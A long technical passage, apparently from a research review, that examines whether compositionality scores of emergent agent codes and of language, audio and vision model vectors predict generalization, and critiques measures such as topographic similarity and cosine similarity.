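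One group calls its codes compositional because receivers understood new sentences, which it takes to be impossible otherwise. Chaabouni and colleagues also found successful generalization with low compositionality scores, but concluded that generalization does not require compositionality. The two groups agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether "compositional" describes how the messages are built or what the agents can do with them. If it describes what the agents can do, measuring the messages can't determine whether a code is compositional.

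There is also a case for strict measures, because a measure is only useful if some codes fail it. Each allowance for variation lets in codes that nobody would call compositional. Tree reconstruction error with cross-entropy gives good scores to the rotated and diagonal codes, but also to synonyms chosen by coin toss and to holistic codes with one symbol per object. Chaabouni and colleagues deliberately made their measures "opinionated". A high positional disentanglement shows that particular positions stand for particular attributes, but a code with a low score may still follow some other rule.

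As a compromise, the fused version of topographic similarity permits one specific departure from regularity, for one pair of attributes, and shows how much this changes the score. Readers can then decide whether a code that needs this exception is still compositional.

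## Do codes that score well generalize better or teach more easily?

Researchers are interested in compositional codes largely because they expect agents with such a code to be able to communicate about combinations they never saw in training, and new agents to learn the code quickly. If high scores reliably predicted these benefits, it would matter less that the measures misjudge some hand-built codes.

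Studies disagree about whether codes that score well generalize better or teach more easily, partly because they test different claims. A high score is sufficient for generalization if every code with a high score generalizes, and necessary if no code generalizes without one. Neither claim requires a strong correlation. If nearly all codes generalize regardless of their score, a high score can be sufficient even if the correlation is close to zero.

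### Low error, low reward

In Andreas's game, the sender describes two objects and the receiver has to reconstruct both, with partial credit. The 100 sender–receiver pairs differed only in their random starting weights. In every run, a third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training.

The drop in reward from training to new object pairs measures how badly a code generalizes. This drop had a correlation of 0.50 with tree reconstruction error, so codes that fitted a compositional model well tended to have smaller drops. But the error also had a correlation of 0.57 with the reward itself, so these codes tended to get lower rewards.

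Empty codes, such as the constant code, explain much of this. Their receivers guess equally badly on familiar and new objects, so their reward can hardly drop. When Andreas kept only the runs with a reward above 0.5 on new pairs, the error still had a correlation of 0.6 with the loss and 0.38 with the reward, so failed runs can't fully explain the smaller loss. But even among the successful runs, codes with a low error earned less reward, and a sender and receiver that learned less in training have less reward to lose.

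Andreas also picked out two codes with very different errors, 4.30 and 2.96. Their rewards were 0.78 and 0.75 in training and 0.61 and 0.59 on new pairs, so the code with the higher error generalized just as well. This is weak evidence, because both rewards fell by more than a fifth on new pairs and the error of 4.30 is probably an overestimate.

### High accuracy with low scores

Chaabouni and colleagues ran a much larger test with the game in which the receiver rebuilds a single object. They varied the number of attributes, the number of values, the message length and the vocabulary, and always allowed at least as many different messages as objects. Both agents were recurrent networks, which process a message one symbol at a time. The agents trained on 90% of the objects and were tested on the other 10%, which combined the same values in new ways. The analysis included only pairs of agents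 with over 99.9% accuracy on the training objects.

The size of the world had a large effect on accuracy on new objects, with a correlation of 0.86. With two attributes of ten values each, the agents got no new objects right, but with 100 values each, they got nearly all of them right.

Larger worlds provide more training examples, but that only partly explains this result. Chaabouni and colleagues also drew 10,000 objects each from worlds with different numbers of values per attribute. Accuracy on new objects was 92.7% with 100 values, 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200. Each colour occurs with 100 shapes in the 100-value world, but with only about 50 of the 200 shapes in the 200-value world. Agents seem to generalize when they have seen each value in a large share of its possible combinations.

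The scores had little effect by comparison. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement tend to fall as the number of possible messages grows, so Chaabouni and colleagues computed correlations separately for each of 141 combinations of settings. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy (*p* < 0.01) in only 4 combinations. Across all three measures, 7 of 423 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

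However, these tests could only detect strong correlations. With ten runs per setting, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at this level, so the tests would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5. In addition, almost all codes in the smallest and largest worlds had about the same accuracy, so there was little variation for the scores to predict.

A more convincing result comes from one setting where objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among codes with more than 98% accuracy on new objects, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. The low-scoring codes show that a high score on either measure isn't necessary for good generalization in this game, whatever the correlation between score and accuracy.

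Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether a high score is sufficient for generalization. For each measure, they took all codes with a score above 0.5, from all settings, and calculated the share with an accuracy above 80% on new objects. This share was 90% for positional disentanglement, 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. They conclude that positional disentanglement is sufficient.

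The 90% success rate among high-scoring codes is only informative if low-scoring codes succeed less often. The 11% may have more to do with the size of the world than with the codes. High topographic similarity is more common when few messages are possible, which only happens in small worlds, and agents in small worlds generalize badly with any code.

### Shuffling the symbols

Chaabouni and colleagues then examined how a code can work without being fully disentangled. They chose one with a positional disentanglement of 0.70 and more than 99% accuracy on new objects. There were 100 symbols and each attribute had 100 values, so two symbols would have been enough to name both attributes, but the messages had three.

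To find out what each position contributes, they shuffled the symbols in that position across all messages and measured how often the trained receiver still got each attribute right. They did the same for a second code, which was just as accurate but had a positional disentanglement of only 0.05. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in percent.

| Positions left intact | First code: attribute 1 | attribute 2 | both | Second code: attribute 1 | attribute 2 | both |
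|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only 3 | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |

In the first code, the third symbol mostly gives attribute 1 and the second mostly gives attribute 2. But these positions use only 98 and 96 different symbols, so some values share a symbol, and the first symbol distinguishes them. The receiver always gets attribute 1 right from the first and third symbols, and attribute 2 from the first and second. Chaabouni and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement" and compare it to ambiguous words, which people usually understand from context.

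In the second code, the receiver needs all three symbols to identify either attribute, and losing any one of them makes most of its answers wrong. Chaabouni and colleagues could not work out the code's rule, but it must have some regularity that the receiver can use, since the receiver understands messages for objects it has never seen. Conklin and Smith would call such a code compositional but irregular. The two codes generalize equally well, and the practical advantage of the first is that a damaged message can still convey one attribute.

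### The task decides which code is easier

Kharitonov and Baroni trained only the receiver, using two codes they wrote by hand for objects with two attributes of 31 values each. One code had a symbol for each attribute, and the other was the sum-and-difference code modulo 31.

The receiver had three tasks for each code. The first was to name the two attribute values, as in the usual game. The second was to calculate two different mixtures of the values, which neither code gives directly. The third was to give the sum and difference of the values modulo 31, which are the two symbols of the second code. The table shows how many passes through the data an LSTM, a recurrent network, needed to learn the training objects perfectly, and how accurate it was on the one-fifth of objects held out of training.

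| Task | Passes: compositional code | Passes: sum and difference | New objects: compositional code | New objects: sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the values | 5.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 8% |
| Calculate other mixtures | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Give sum and difference | 20.1 | 5.5 | 6% | 97% |

The results for the first and last tasks are nearly the reverse of each other. The GRU, a second type of recurrent network, showed the same pattern, with 5.6 versus 37.2 passes for naming the values and 57.4 versus 5.7 for the sum and difference.

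In another experiment, the receiver had to locate points on a plane. One code gave the two coordinates, rounded to a grid. The other rotated the plane by 45 degrees first, so each symbol depended on both coordinates. The receiver learned both codes about equally fast and well, because the last layer of a typical network can undo a rotation as easily as copy its input.

Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional code has no special advantage independent of the task. They suggest that researchers should perhaps pursue fast learning and generalization directly, rather than compositionality.

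In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) accept the first point but not the second. Any task, however strange, becomes easy if the message already contains the answer. In ordinary life, they argue, the same factors matter for many different tasks, which is why languages have a word for water but not for "water and the wind is blowing".

The first row of the table also supports the traditional view. When the receiver has to name the attributes, as in most signalling games, it reaches 97% accuracy with the compositional code and 8% with the entangled one. The entangled codes of Chaabouni and colleagues were over 99% accurate on the same kind of task, probably because the sender and receiver were trained together. In a trained pair, the sender adapts to the receiver, so it is likely to settle on messages that this receiver can decode. With a hand-written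 entangled code, the receiver has to learn modular arithmetic by itself.

### Teaching a code to new agents

If an entangled code works because two agents have adapted to each other, a new receiver should have more trouble with it. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with pairs that were at least 80% accurate on new objects. They fixed the sender's weights and trained new receivers from scratch. Some receivers had the original architecture, some were a tenth of the size, and some were feed-forward networks, which read the whole message at once.

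Here the scores were good predictors. With three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.87 with how fast receivers of the original type learned and 0.79 with their accuracy on new objects. The same two correlations were 0.71 and 0.54 for the small receivers, and 0.35 and 0.48 for the feed-forward networks. Both kinds of disentanglement gave nearly the same results.

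The relationship weakened as messages got longer. With 12-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 50, no measure had a significant positive correlation with new receivers' accuracy on new objects, though topographic similarity still had a correlation of 0.49 with how fast receivers of the original type learned.

Chaabouni and colleagues compare compositionality to a dominant gene. They suggest that it may arise by chance and then spread because compositional codes are easier to pass on. On this view, a code might become compositional because it has to be taught rather than because it has to describe new objects.

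*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* reports that new senders and new receivers both learned a code with a topographic similarity of 1 faster than a shuffled version with 0.21, and learned codes in between at intermediate speeds. When a new sender learned a code with low topographic similarity, the topographic similarity of its own messages first rose above that of the code and later fell back. The training method therefore stops each new sender early, before it has copied the code's irregularities.

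*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* tested new agents that learned by copying, without playing the game. They copied 30 trained pairs, whose codes had topographic similarities between 0.26 and 0.43. New senders learned to reproduce the pairs' messages, and new receivers learned to reproduce their answers. The new agents needed fewer training passes when topographic similarity was higher, with correlations of −0.65 for senders and −0.80 for receivers. The original pair's accuracy was a weaker predictor (−0.53 and −0.72). However, the temporary rise in topographic similarity did not occur in this study.

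In the same study, a new sender had to copy several codes at once. With ordinary supervised learning, it learned a roughly even mixture of them. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded each matching symbol, it mostly copied the codes with higher topographic similarity. The proposed explanation is that supervised learning pushes the sender to fit all the examples, while reinforcement learning lets it settle on whichever code is easiest to match. If so, imitation can make compositional codes more common without anyone selecting for them.

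### Receivers that memorize

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, argue that ordinary training hides the connection between compositionality and generalization. They split the loss that the two agents minimize into two parts:

loss = *H*(object | message) + average over messages of *D*( ideal receiver, actual receiver )

The first part is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. It is 0 if every message refers to a single object. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* to measure how far the receiver's guesses are from those of an ideal receiver for that sender.

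A holistic code can bring the first part to 0 as well as a compositional one can. Only the second part gives the sender an incentive to use messages that the receiver finds easy to learn. But if the receiver memorizes the training messages, the second part and the incentive almost disappear during training, while the receiver gets worse on new objects.

Rita and colleagues tested this in a world of a million objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values, and trained the agents on 4,000 of them. In some runs, they replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every update of the sender, then trained the new one for a limited number of steps. In others, they kept the receiver but used standard methods against memorization, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They measured accuracy on new objects with a separate, newly trained receiver.

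| Receiver during training | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalization | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Replaced, stopped before it memorizes | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Replaced, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Accuracy and topographic similarity rose together, and both fell if the new receivers trained for too few or too many steps. Codes from standard training all had similar scores at the low end of the range, and Rita and colleagues suggest this is why Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation.

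That explanation fits their own standard runs better than it fits the earlier study, where topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 even among the most accurate codes. The newly trained receiver may be a more important difference. Chaabouni and colleagues also found strong correlations when they used new receivers, so the two studies largely agree on this point.

The imitation study used a world of the same size, trained on 5,315 objects, and found a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects. Its main text attributes this number to Rita and colleagues, but its appendix presents it as a result from the study's own 30 pairs. The appendix gives the rank correlation as 0.83 in the text and 0.81 in the table. Rita and colleagues describe the correlation they found as strong and show it in a plot.

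Differences in how well the pairs trained explain little of the 0.83 correlation between topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects. Accuracy on ordinary validation objects, a measure of how well a pair trained, had a correlation of 0.57 with topographic similarity and 0.75 with accuracy on new objects. Holding validation accuracy constant lowers the 0.83 correlation only to about 0.74.

### How the choice of codes changes the correlation

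The studies used very different worlds and compared different sets of codes.

| Study | Objects | Share used in training | Codes compared | Correlation of topographic similarity with accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | 25 to 10,000 | 90% | Runs with identical settings | Rarely significant |
| *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* | 64 | 88% | Runs with different amounts of pre-training | 0.93 |
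| Rita and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | Runs with different receiver training | Strong |
| The imitation study | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 30 trained pairs | 0.83 |

A score can predict accuracy only if accuracy varies. In the largest worlds of Chaabouni and colleagues, the agents saw most combinations in training and nearly always succeeded. Accuracy was far from perfect in a world of a million objects with a few thousand training examples. The 30 pairs in the imitation study completely reconstructed 57% of new objects on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which left much more variation for a score to predict.

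In small worlds, agents trained in the ordinary way usually fail on new objects, and only unusually regular codes succeed. The iterated learning study held back 8 of its 64 objects from training. Two agents that played together throughout got 14% of these new objects right. Replacing both agents with new ones in every generation raised accuracy to 85% and also raised topographic similarity.

That study's correlation of 0.93 comes from runs in which the researchers varied how long new agents trained before playing. Too little or too much training lowers both topographic similarity and accuracy, so the two would rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. Similarly, in the experiments of Rita and colleagues, memorization by the receiver could lower the score and the accuracy separately.

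Pooling different settings can also hide a correlation. Topographic similarity and positional disentanglement are almost uncorrelated across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' successful runs. But in the three-symbol setting, each had a correlation of 0.87 with how fast new receivers learned. Two measures that correlate this strongly with a third must have a correlation of at least 0.51 with each other. They therefore agree fairly well within that setting, and differences between settings hide the agreement.

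Results also depend on whether failed runs are excluded. Andreas included all runs at first, and empty codes affected the result. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided this by requiring near-perfect training accuracy. But this rule also excludes codes so irregular that the receiver can't learn the training objects. The remaining codes are all learnable to some degree, which could weaken any correlation with generalization.

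### How the choice of measure changes the result

Chaabouni and colleagues found positional disentanglement the best guarantee of generalization and topographic similarity the worst. In the imitation study, the order was reversed. Positional disentanglement had a nonsignificant correlation of 0.29 with accuracy on new objects, while bag-of-symbols disentanglement had a correlation of 0.74. A measure that works well for three-symbol messages about two attributes may not suit ten-symbol messages about six.

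In an extreme case from *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) trained senders in two stages. In the first, several target objects shared a single property, such as being blue, and the sender learned a codebook with an entry for each property. In the second, it combined entries to describe whole objects. With synthetic objects that had five attributes, receivers identified every new combination correctly, even without second-stage training. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement was 0.98, but positional disentanglement was 0.05, because an entry had the same meaning wherever it appeared in the message. Someone using only the positional measure would conclude that a non-compositional code had generalized perfectly.

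Carmeli and colleagues also encoded the same kind of information as QR code images, in which the attributes do not correspond to visible parts. Agents that skipped the first stage reached 98% accuracy on new combinations. Context independence and both kinds of disentanglement were at most 0.01. This looks like generalization without compositionality, and the result does not depend on a single measure. But the receiver chose among images, so the messages may have described visual patterns that the measures do not capture. The codes may be built from parts other than the researchers' attributes.

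Rita and colleagues found that preventing memorization in games with photographs improved accuracy on new images, from 39% to 69% in one case, but the improvement was not correlated with topographic similarity.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, tested whether codes are useful outside the game. They trained senders on photographs, then trained a language model on the senders' messages before training it on a small amount of text in a human language. For Hebrew, a code's usefulness for this purpose had a correlation of 0.003 with its topographic similarity and 0.74 with the agents' accuracy on new images. Apparently, a code needs properties that topographic similarity does not measure to be useful preparation for human language.

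### Sufficient or necessary?

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that compositionality is sufficient but not necessary for generalization, while Auersperger and Pecina conclude that it is necessary but not sufficient. Auersperger and Pecina used the same game with two attributes of 100 values, but argue that testing on randomly selected objects is too easy because the agents have already seen every value in many combinations.

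They therefore included the value 0 in only three training objects, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test used the other 196 objects that contain a 0, and an easier test used new combinations of the other values. They trained 20 pairs with the architecture of Chaabouni and colleagues and 20 with networks that use a modified form of attention to focus on individual symbols.

| | Original architecture | Attention-based architecture |
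|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary new combinations | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, combinations with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No pair with low topographic similarity and low positional disentanglement succeeded on the hard test. This is the evidence that compositionality is necessary for success. Many pairs with high scores still failed, usually because they consistently mistook the 0 for one particular other value. Some made this mistake in only one of the two positions and got about half of the objects right.

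Most of the low scores come from the original architecture, which failed the hard test in every run, and this weakens the evidence that generalizing well requires a high score. Those sender-receiver pairs may have failed because of their networks rather than their codes. Auersperger and Pecina also computed the scores on the same objects as the hard test, so a sender's poor handling of the rare value could lower both its score and its accuracy. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement was also higher for the architecture that always failed.

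The two conclusions are also about different tests. On ordinary new combinations, the original architecture reached 91% with fairly low positional disentanglement, which agrees with Chaabouni and colleagues. Agents can probably generalize with a somewhat irregular code when they have seen each value in dozens of combinations, but not when they have seen it in only three objects.

There is stronger evidence that a high score is not sufficient for generalization. Auersperger and Pecina gave new receivers a hand-written code in which every value had its own symbol, sometimes doubled, and the attributes came in a fixed order. Receivers with the original architecture got 44% of the objects with the rare value right. A version with a fifth as many hidden units got 81% right, and attention-based receivers got essentially all of them right. All three used the same code, so no score computed from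 the messages could have predicted the difference.

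## How closely do the internal vectors of trained networks fit a compositional model?

The vectors inside trained networks usually fit a compositional model better than chance, but far from perfectly. How good the fit looks depends heavily on the measure. Cosine similarity, which many studies report, can be close to 1 for vectors with no compositional structure.

### A classifier for digits

Andreas first applied tree reconstruction error to a few-shot image classifier. The images showed handwritten digits with various colours, backgrounds and stroke types. Each concept was a single attribute or a pair of them, such as an 8 on a black background. The network was given two examples of a concept and had to classify a third image as belonging to it or not. It merged the two examples into one vector for the concept and compared that with the vector for the third image.

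Andreas used cosine distance to fit the concept vectors with sums of attribute vectors, and repeated this throughout training. The experiment concerned the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network first reduces its errors and then compresses its representations by discarding information about the input. Andreas suspected that this compression makes the representations compositional.

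The results are consistent with this. The tree reconstruction error and the mutual information between inputs and concept vectors both rose at first, then fell together after the mutual information peaked. Over ten training runs, their correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.71 after the peak.

However, as with the constant code, the error is low at the start of training because the vectors hardly distinguish between inputs. The later fall could have a similar cause if vectors that carry less information are easier to fit. Andreas also points to known limitations of the method for estimating mutual information. Measurements from successive stages of one run are not independent, so the tiny *p*-values (below 10⁻⁸) overstate the evidence. The networks were also only 75.2% accurate on average, partly because two examples often fit several concepts.

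### Two-word phrases

In the other experiment with vectors, Andreas examined individual phrases, training word vectors on 250 million words of text and giving each two-word phrase its own vector, as if it were a single word. An idiom's vector should be far from any sum of vectors for its words if those vectors must also fit other phrases containing the same words.

Andreas compared the errors with human ratings of how compositional noun compounds are, on a scale from 0 to 5, where "gravy train" has a low rating and "graduate student" a high one. Phrases that people found more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the rank correlation was −0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. The extremes fit the trend well. The phrases with the lowest errors included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg".

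Even this weak relationship may have little to do with meaning. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* notes that common phrases tend to get higher scores than rare ones in this set of ratings. A network also has less text to learn from for rare phrases, so their vectors are probably noisier and harder to fit.

### Phrases in language models

The same study examined four small language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. Its 823,000 phrases came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with syntax trees that show how to split each phrase into two parts. The study recorded each model's vectors for the whole phrase and for each part. Each vector was either the average over all tokens (words or pieces of words) or the vector at a single token, which was the last token in GPT-2 and the start token in the other three models.

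The study then tried to predict the phrase's vector from those of its parts with six composition functions. Three had nothing to fit: adding the two vectors, copying the left one, and copying the right one. The others were a weighted sum, an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant term), and a small neural network. For "green eggs and ham", the affine function for BERT's start token was

*r*(green eggs and ham) ≈ 12·*r*(green eggs) + 20·*r*(and ham) + β

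The weights are large because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so only the weights' sizes relative to each other and to β matter. The right part generally got more weight than the left.

On held-out phrases, the affine function had the highest cosine similarity for most models and kinds of vector. The more flexible neural network rarely did better. The affine function's average similarity was 0.93 for BERT's start token and 0.9995 for RoBERTa's, but for RoBERTa, copying only the left part of the phrase gave 0.9985.

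### Vectors that all point the same way

The vectors of language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so that any two of them have a high cosine similarity regardless of what they represent. Researchers call this anisotropy. It can arise when all the vectors share a large mean. Suppose a network computes these vectors for the four objects of our running example:

| Object | Vector |
|---|---|
| blue circle | (10, 1) |
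| blue square | (10, −1) |
| red circle | (10, −1) |
| red square | (10, 1) |

The first number is always 10, so it carries no information. The second number follows the pattern of the first symbol in the parity code, which no sum of a colour term and a shape term can reproduce. If we fit an additive model by minimizing squared distance, it predicts the same vector, (10, 0), for every object. That prediction's cosine similarity to each actual vector is still 10/√101, or about 0.995.

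Cosine similarity can be high even when the prediction for a left-out object is wrong. For the red square, the prediction is (10, −1) + (10, −1) − (10, 1) = (10, −3), but the actual vector is (10, 1). The second coordinate, which is the one that matters, has the wrong sign and three times the correct magnitude, yet the cosine similarity is still 0.92.

Copying the blue square's vector as a prediction for the red square gives a cosine similarity of 0.98, which beats the additive model's 0.92. Shuffling the four labels and refitting always gives 0.995 or 1, so the seemingly excellent 0.995 is the lowest score any labeling can produce. Subtracting the mean vector, (10, 0), before comparing lowers the additive model's cosine similarity for the left-out red square from 0.92 to −1. The model fitted to all four objects explains none of the variance around the mean (*R*² = 0).

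*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* uses another baseline, the distance between the predicted vector and the vector of a random phrase. It divides the distance between the predicted and correct vectors by this baseline. A ratio of 0 means that the prediction is perfect, and a ratio of 1 means that it is no closer to the correct vector than to the random one.

| Vectors | Cosine similarity, affine | Error ratio, affine | Error ratio, copying the right part |
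|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 0.907 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.990 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DeBERTa, average | 0.963 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2, average | 0.998 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, start token | 0.9995 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa, start token | 0.9997 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

DeBERTa's start token has the highest cosine similarity and by far the worst ratio. The ratio is also flawed, because a worse prediction can get a better ratio if it is even further from random phrases. For DeBERTa's start token, copying the left part gives a ratio of only 0.47, although the copied vector is more than eight times as far from the correct vector as the affine function's prediction.

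The last column gives more reason to doubt that the models compose phrases, because copying the right part does almost as well as the affine function for most of these vectors. One likely reason is that the syntax trees often split a phrase into a single word and a long remainder, as in "evaluate" and "the progress of therapy", so the right part contains most of the phrase.

Vectors averaged over a phrase's tokens also fit well almost by construction. If a token's vector didn't depend on its context, the average for a phrase would be roughly a weighted average of the averages for its parts. Longer phrases did fit better with these vectors, and the correlation between phrase length and fit was between 0.71 and 0.79 for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

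### Idioms and human ratings

The study also tested whether idioms are harder to predict from their parts. Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). To control for frequency, the study matched each idiom with ordinary phrases that were about as common and had the same grammatical structure. For instance, it paired "Devil's advocate" with "Baker's town".

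The affine function's fit correlated with people's ratings at 0.19 for RoBERTa's start token, 0.14 for RoBERTa's averages and 0.13 for BERT's averages. The other correlations were close to zero. When people had rated an idiom as less compositional than its partner, the idiom had the worse fit only 60% of the time even with the best model, and chance is 50%.

A simpler test compared models with people on which part of a phrase contributes more to its meaning. People rated "gas" as more important in "noble gas", but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to its vector for "noble". Across all the models, the part with the closer vector matched people's choice only 44% to 53% of the time.

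The study concludes that language models may not distinguish well between compositional and non-compositional phrases. But the fit is a poor test of this, because it also depends on other properties of the phrase. Its correlation with the number of words was as high as 0.45, far above any correlation with human ratings, while the ratings hardly depended on length. With RoBERTa's start token, two of the worst-fitting phrases were "worse than none" and "cases apart", which are much less idiomatic than "gravy train". A high error for a single phrase is therefore weak evidence that the phrase is an idiom, or that the model treats it as one.

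### Sounds in combination

*Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* tests whether a network's vector for a recording of speech and birdsong is the sum of its vectors for speech and for birdsong. It compares three networks, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which were trained on speech alone, and CLAP, which was trained to match many kinds of sound with text. The larger of its two datasets, FSD50K, has 200 sound labels that occur in 1,289 combinations.

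The study averages the vectors of all recordings with the same combination of labels, then uses linear regression to find one vector per label. It leaves out about a fifth of the combinations, predicts their average vectors, and repeats this for 20 random splits. The results concern these averages, and individual recordings may fit much worse.

The study uses two baselines. The first shuffles the labels among the combinations used in the fit, and the study reports the best of 100 shuffles. The second uses label overlap instead of adding label vectors. It either copies the vector of the combination that shares the most labels with the missing one, or averages the vectors of all known combinations, weighted by how many labels each shares with the missing one.

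The table gives three of the study's five measures for FSD50K. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the mean and then measures how closely the similarities among the predicted vectors match those among the real ones. The retrieval rate is how often the real vector is among the five nearest neighbours of the prediction. Each cell gives the scores for the additive model, shuffled labels and label overlap, in that order.

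| Network | Cosine similarity | CKA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.67 / 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.04 / 0.52 |
| HuBERT | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.11 |

Only CLAP's vectors fit the additive model better than both baselines. HuBERT has a much higher cosine similarity than CLAP, but it gets the same score with shuffled labels, and its CKA is close to zero. The toy example shows the same pattern, with a large shared mean hiding the lack of structure.

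CLAP's lead over label overlap is modest, however. The labels are hierarchical, so a recording of a bird may also have the labels for wild animals and animals in general. A missing combination can therefore be very similar to a known one, and copying the known one achieves most of the additive model's score.

The comparison may also be biased against the speech networks. For FSD50K, the regression has no constant term, so the shared mean has to come from the label vectors. The prediction then tends to include too much of the mean for a recording with five labels and too little for a recording with one, whereas copying or averaging known vectors preserves the mean. The study subtracts the mean for its second dataset, CHiME-Home, where HuBERT's relative error is 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for label overlap. But shuffled labels also give 0.13, so centring doesn't reveal any clear additive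 structure.

CHiME-Home is too small for firm conclusions. It has seven labels and 66 usable combinations, so each test involves about 13 candidates, and random guessing would succeed at retrieval about 38% of the time. CLAP's CKA of 0.76 is barely above the best shuffle's 0.73.

### Does generalization require this geometry?

So far, the additive model has been the researcher's choice. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, instead derive it from assumptions about generalization. They consider a fixed network that turns images into vectors, with a separate linear classifier for each attribute. For our four objects, one classifier decides between blue and red, and the other between circle and square. The classifiers train on some combinations and have to meet three requirements:

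- Divisibility: every combination of attribute values has a region of the vector space that the classifiers assign to it.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers are right about all combinations.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give every image the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes that every attribute has two values and that the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. For *k* attributes, there are two versions of the rule for permitted sets. One permits any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other permits sets of *k* + 1, consisting of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single attribute. If the requirements hold under either rule, the vector for a combination *c* is a sum with one term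 for each attribute:

*z*(*c*) = *u*₁(*c*₁) + *u*₂(*c*₂) + … + *u*ₖ(*c*ₖ)

In addition, the change in the vector when one attribute changes is perpendicular to the change for any other attribute.

With four objects, the sum places the vectors at the corners of a parallelogram, and the right angles make it a rectangle. A slanted parallelogram can violate stability. Suppose the blue circle is at (0, 0), the blue square at (2, 0), the red circle at (1, 2) and the red square at (3, 2). Both rules permit any three objects as a training set. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between blue and red. This boundary is horizontal if the red square is missing from the training set, but tilted if the red circle is missing. Both boundaries classify all four objects correctly, but they give different probabilities, which violates stability. In a rectangle, the boundary is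 the same whichever object is missing.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that a sum with perpendicular changes is sufficient for this kind of generalization. They also show that *k* attributes require at least *k* dimensions, however many values each attribute has. For example, two dimensions are too few for three attributes with two values each, because the attributes have eight combinations and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

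The title's claim that generalization "requires" this geometry depends heavily on stability. Without stability, each vector only has to be on the correct side of every boundary and can otherwise be anywhere. Uselis and colleagues construct examples with perfect classification in which the best-fitting sum has an *R*² of only 0.32. A network can therefore generalize to new combinations without this geometry if its classifiers are right but not equally confident after every permitted training set. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization that may hold only approximately. The theorem also assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, whereas in practice the network itself learns from one particular dataset.

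### How close image networks come

Uselis and colleagues then measured the geometry of existing networks, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The three main datasets systematically vary attributes such as shape, size and position. One has 180,000 combinations of only 49 attribute values, so an additive model cannot fit it by memorizing combinations.

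For each attribute value, the additive model uses the average vector of all images with that value. The score is *R*², which already subtracts the mean, but a single dominant direction can still inflate it. In one of their constructed examples, the vectors contain no information about the second attribute, yet *R*² is 0.991. They therefore whiten the vectors (rescale them to vary equally in all directions), which lowers the score in the example to 0.564. They also discard directions that the attribute classifiers don't use, since a network may represent much more than the attributes in the dataset.

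The trained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. A sum of attribute vectors therefore captures a substantial part of the relevant variation but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the fit comes from the architecture and the images, just as untrained senders in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments sent similar messages for similar objects.

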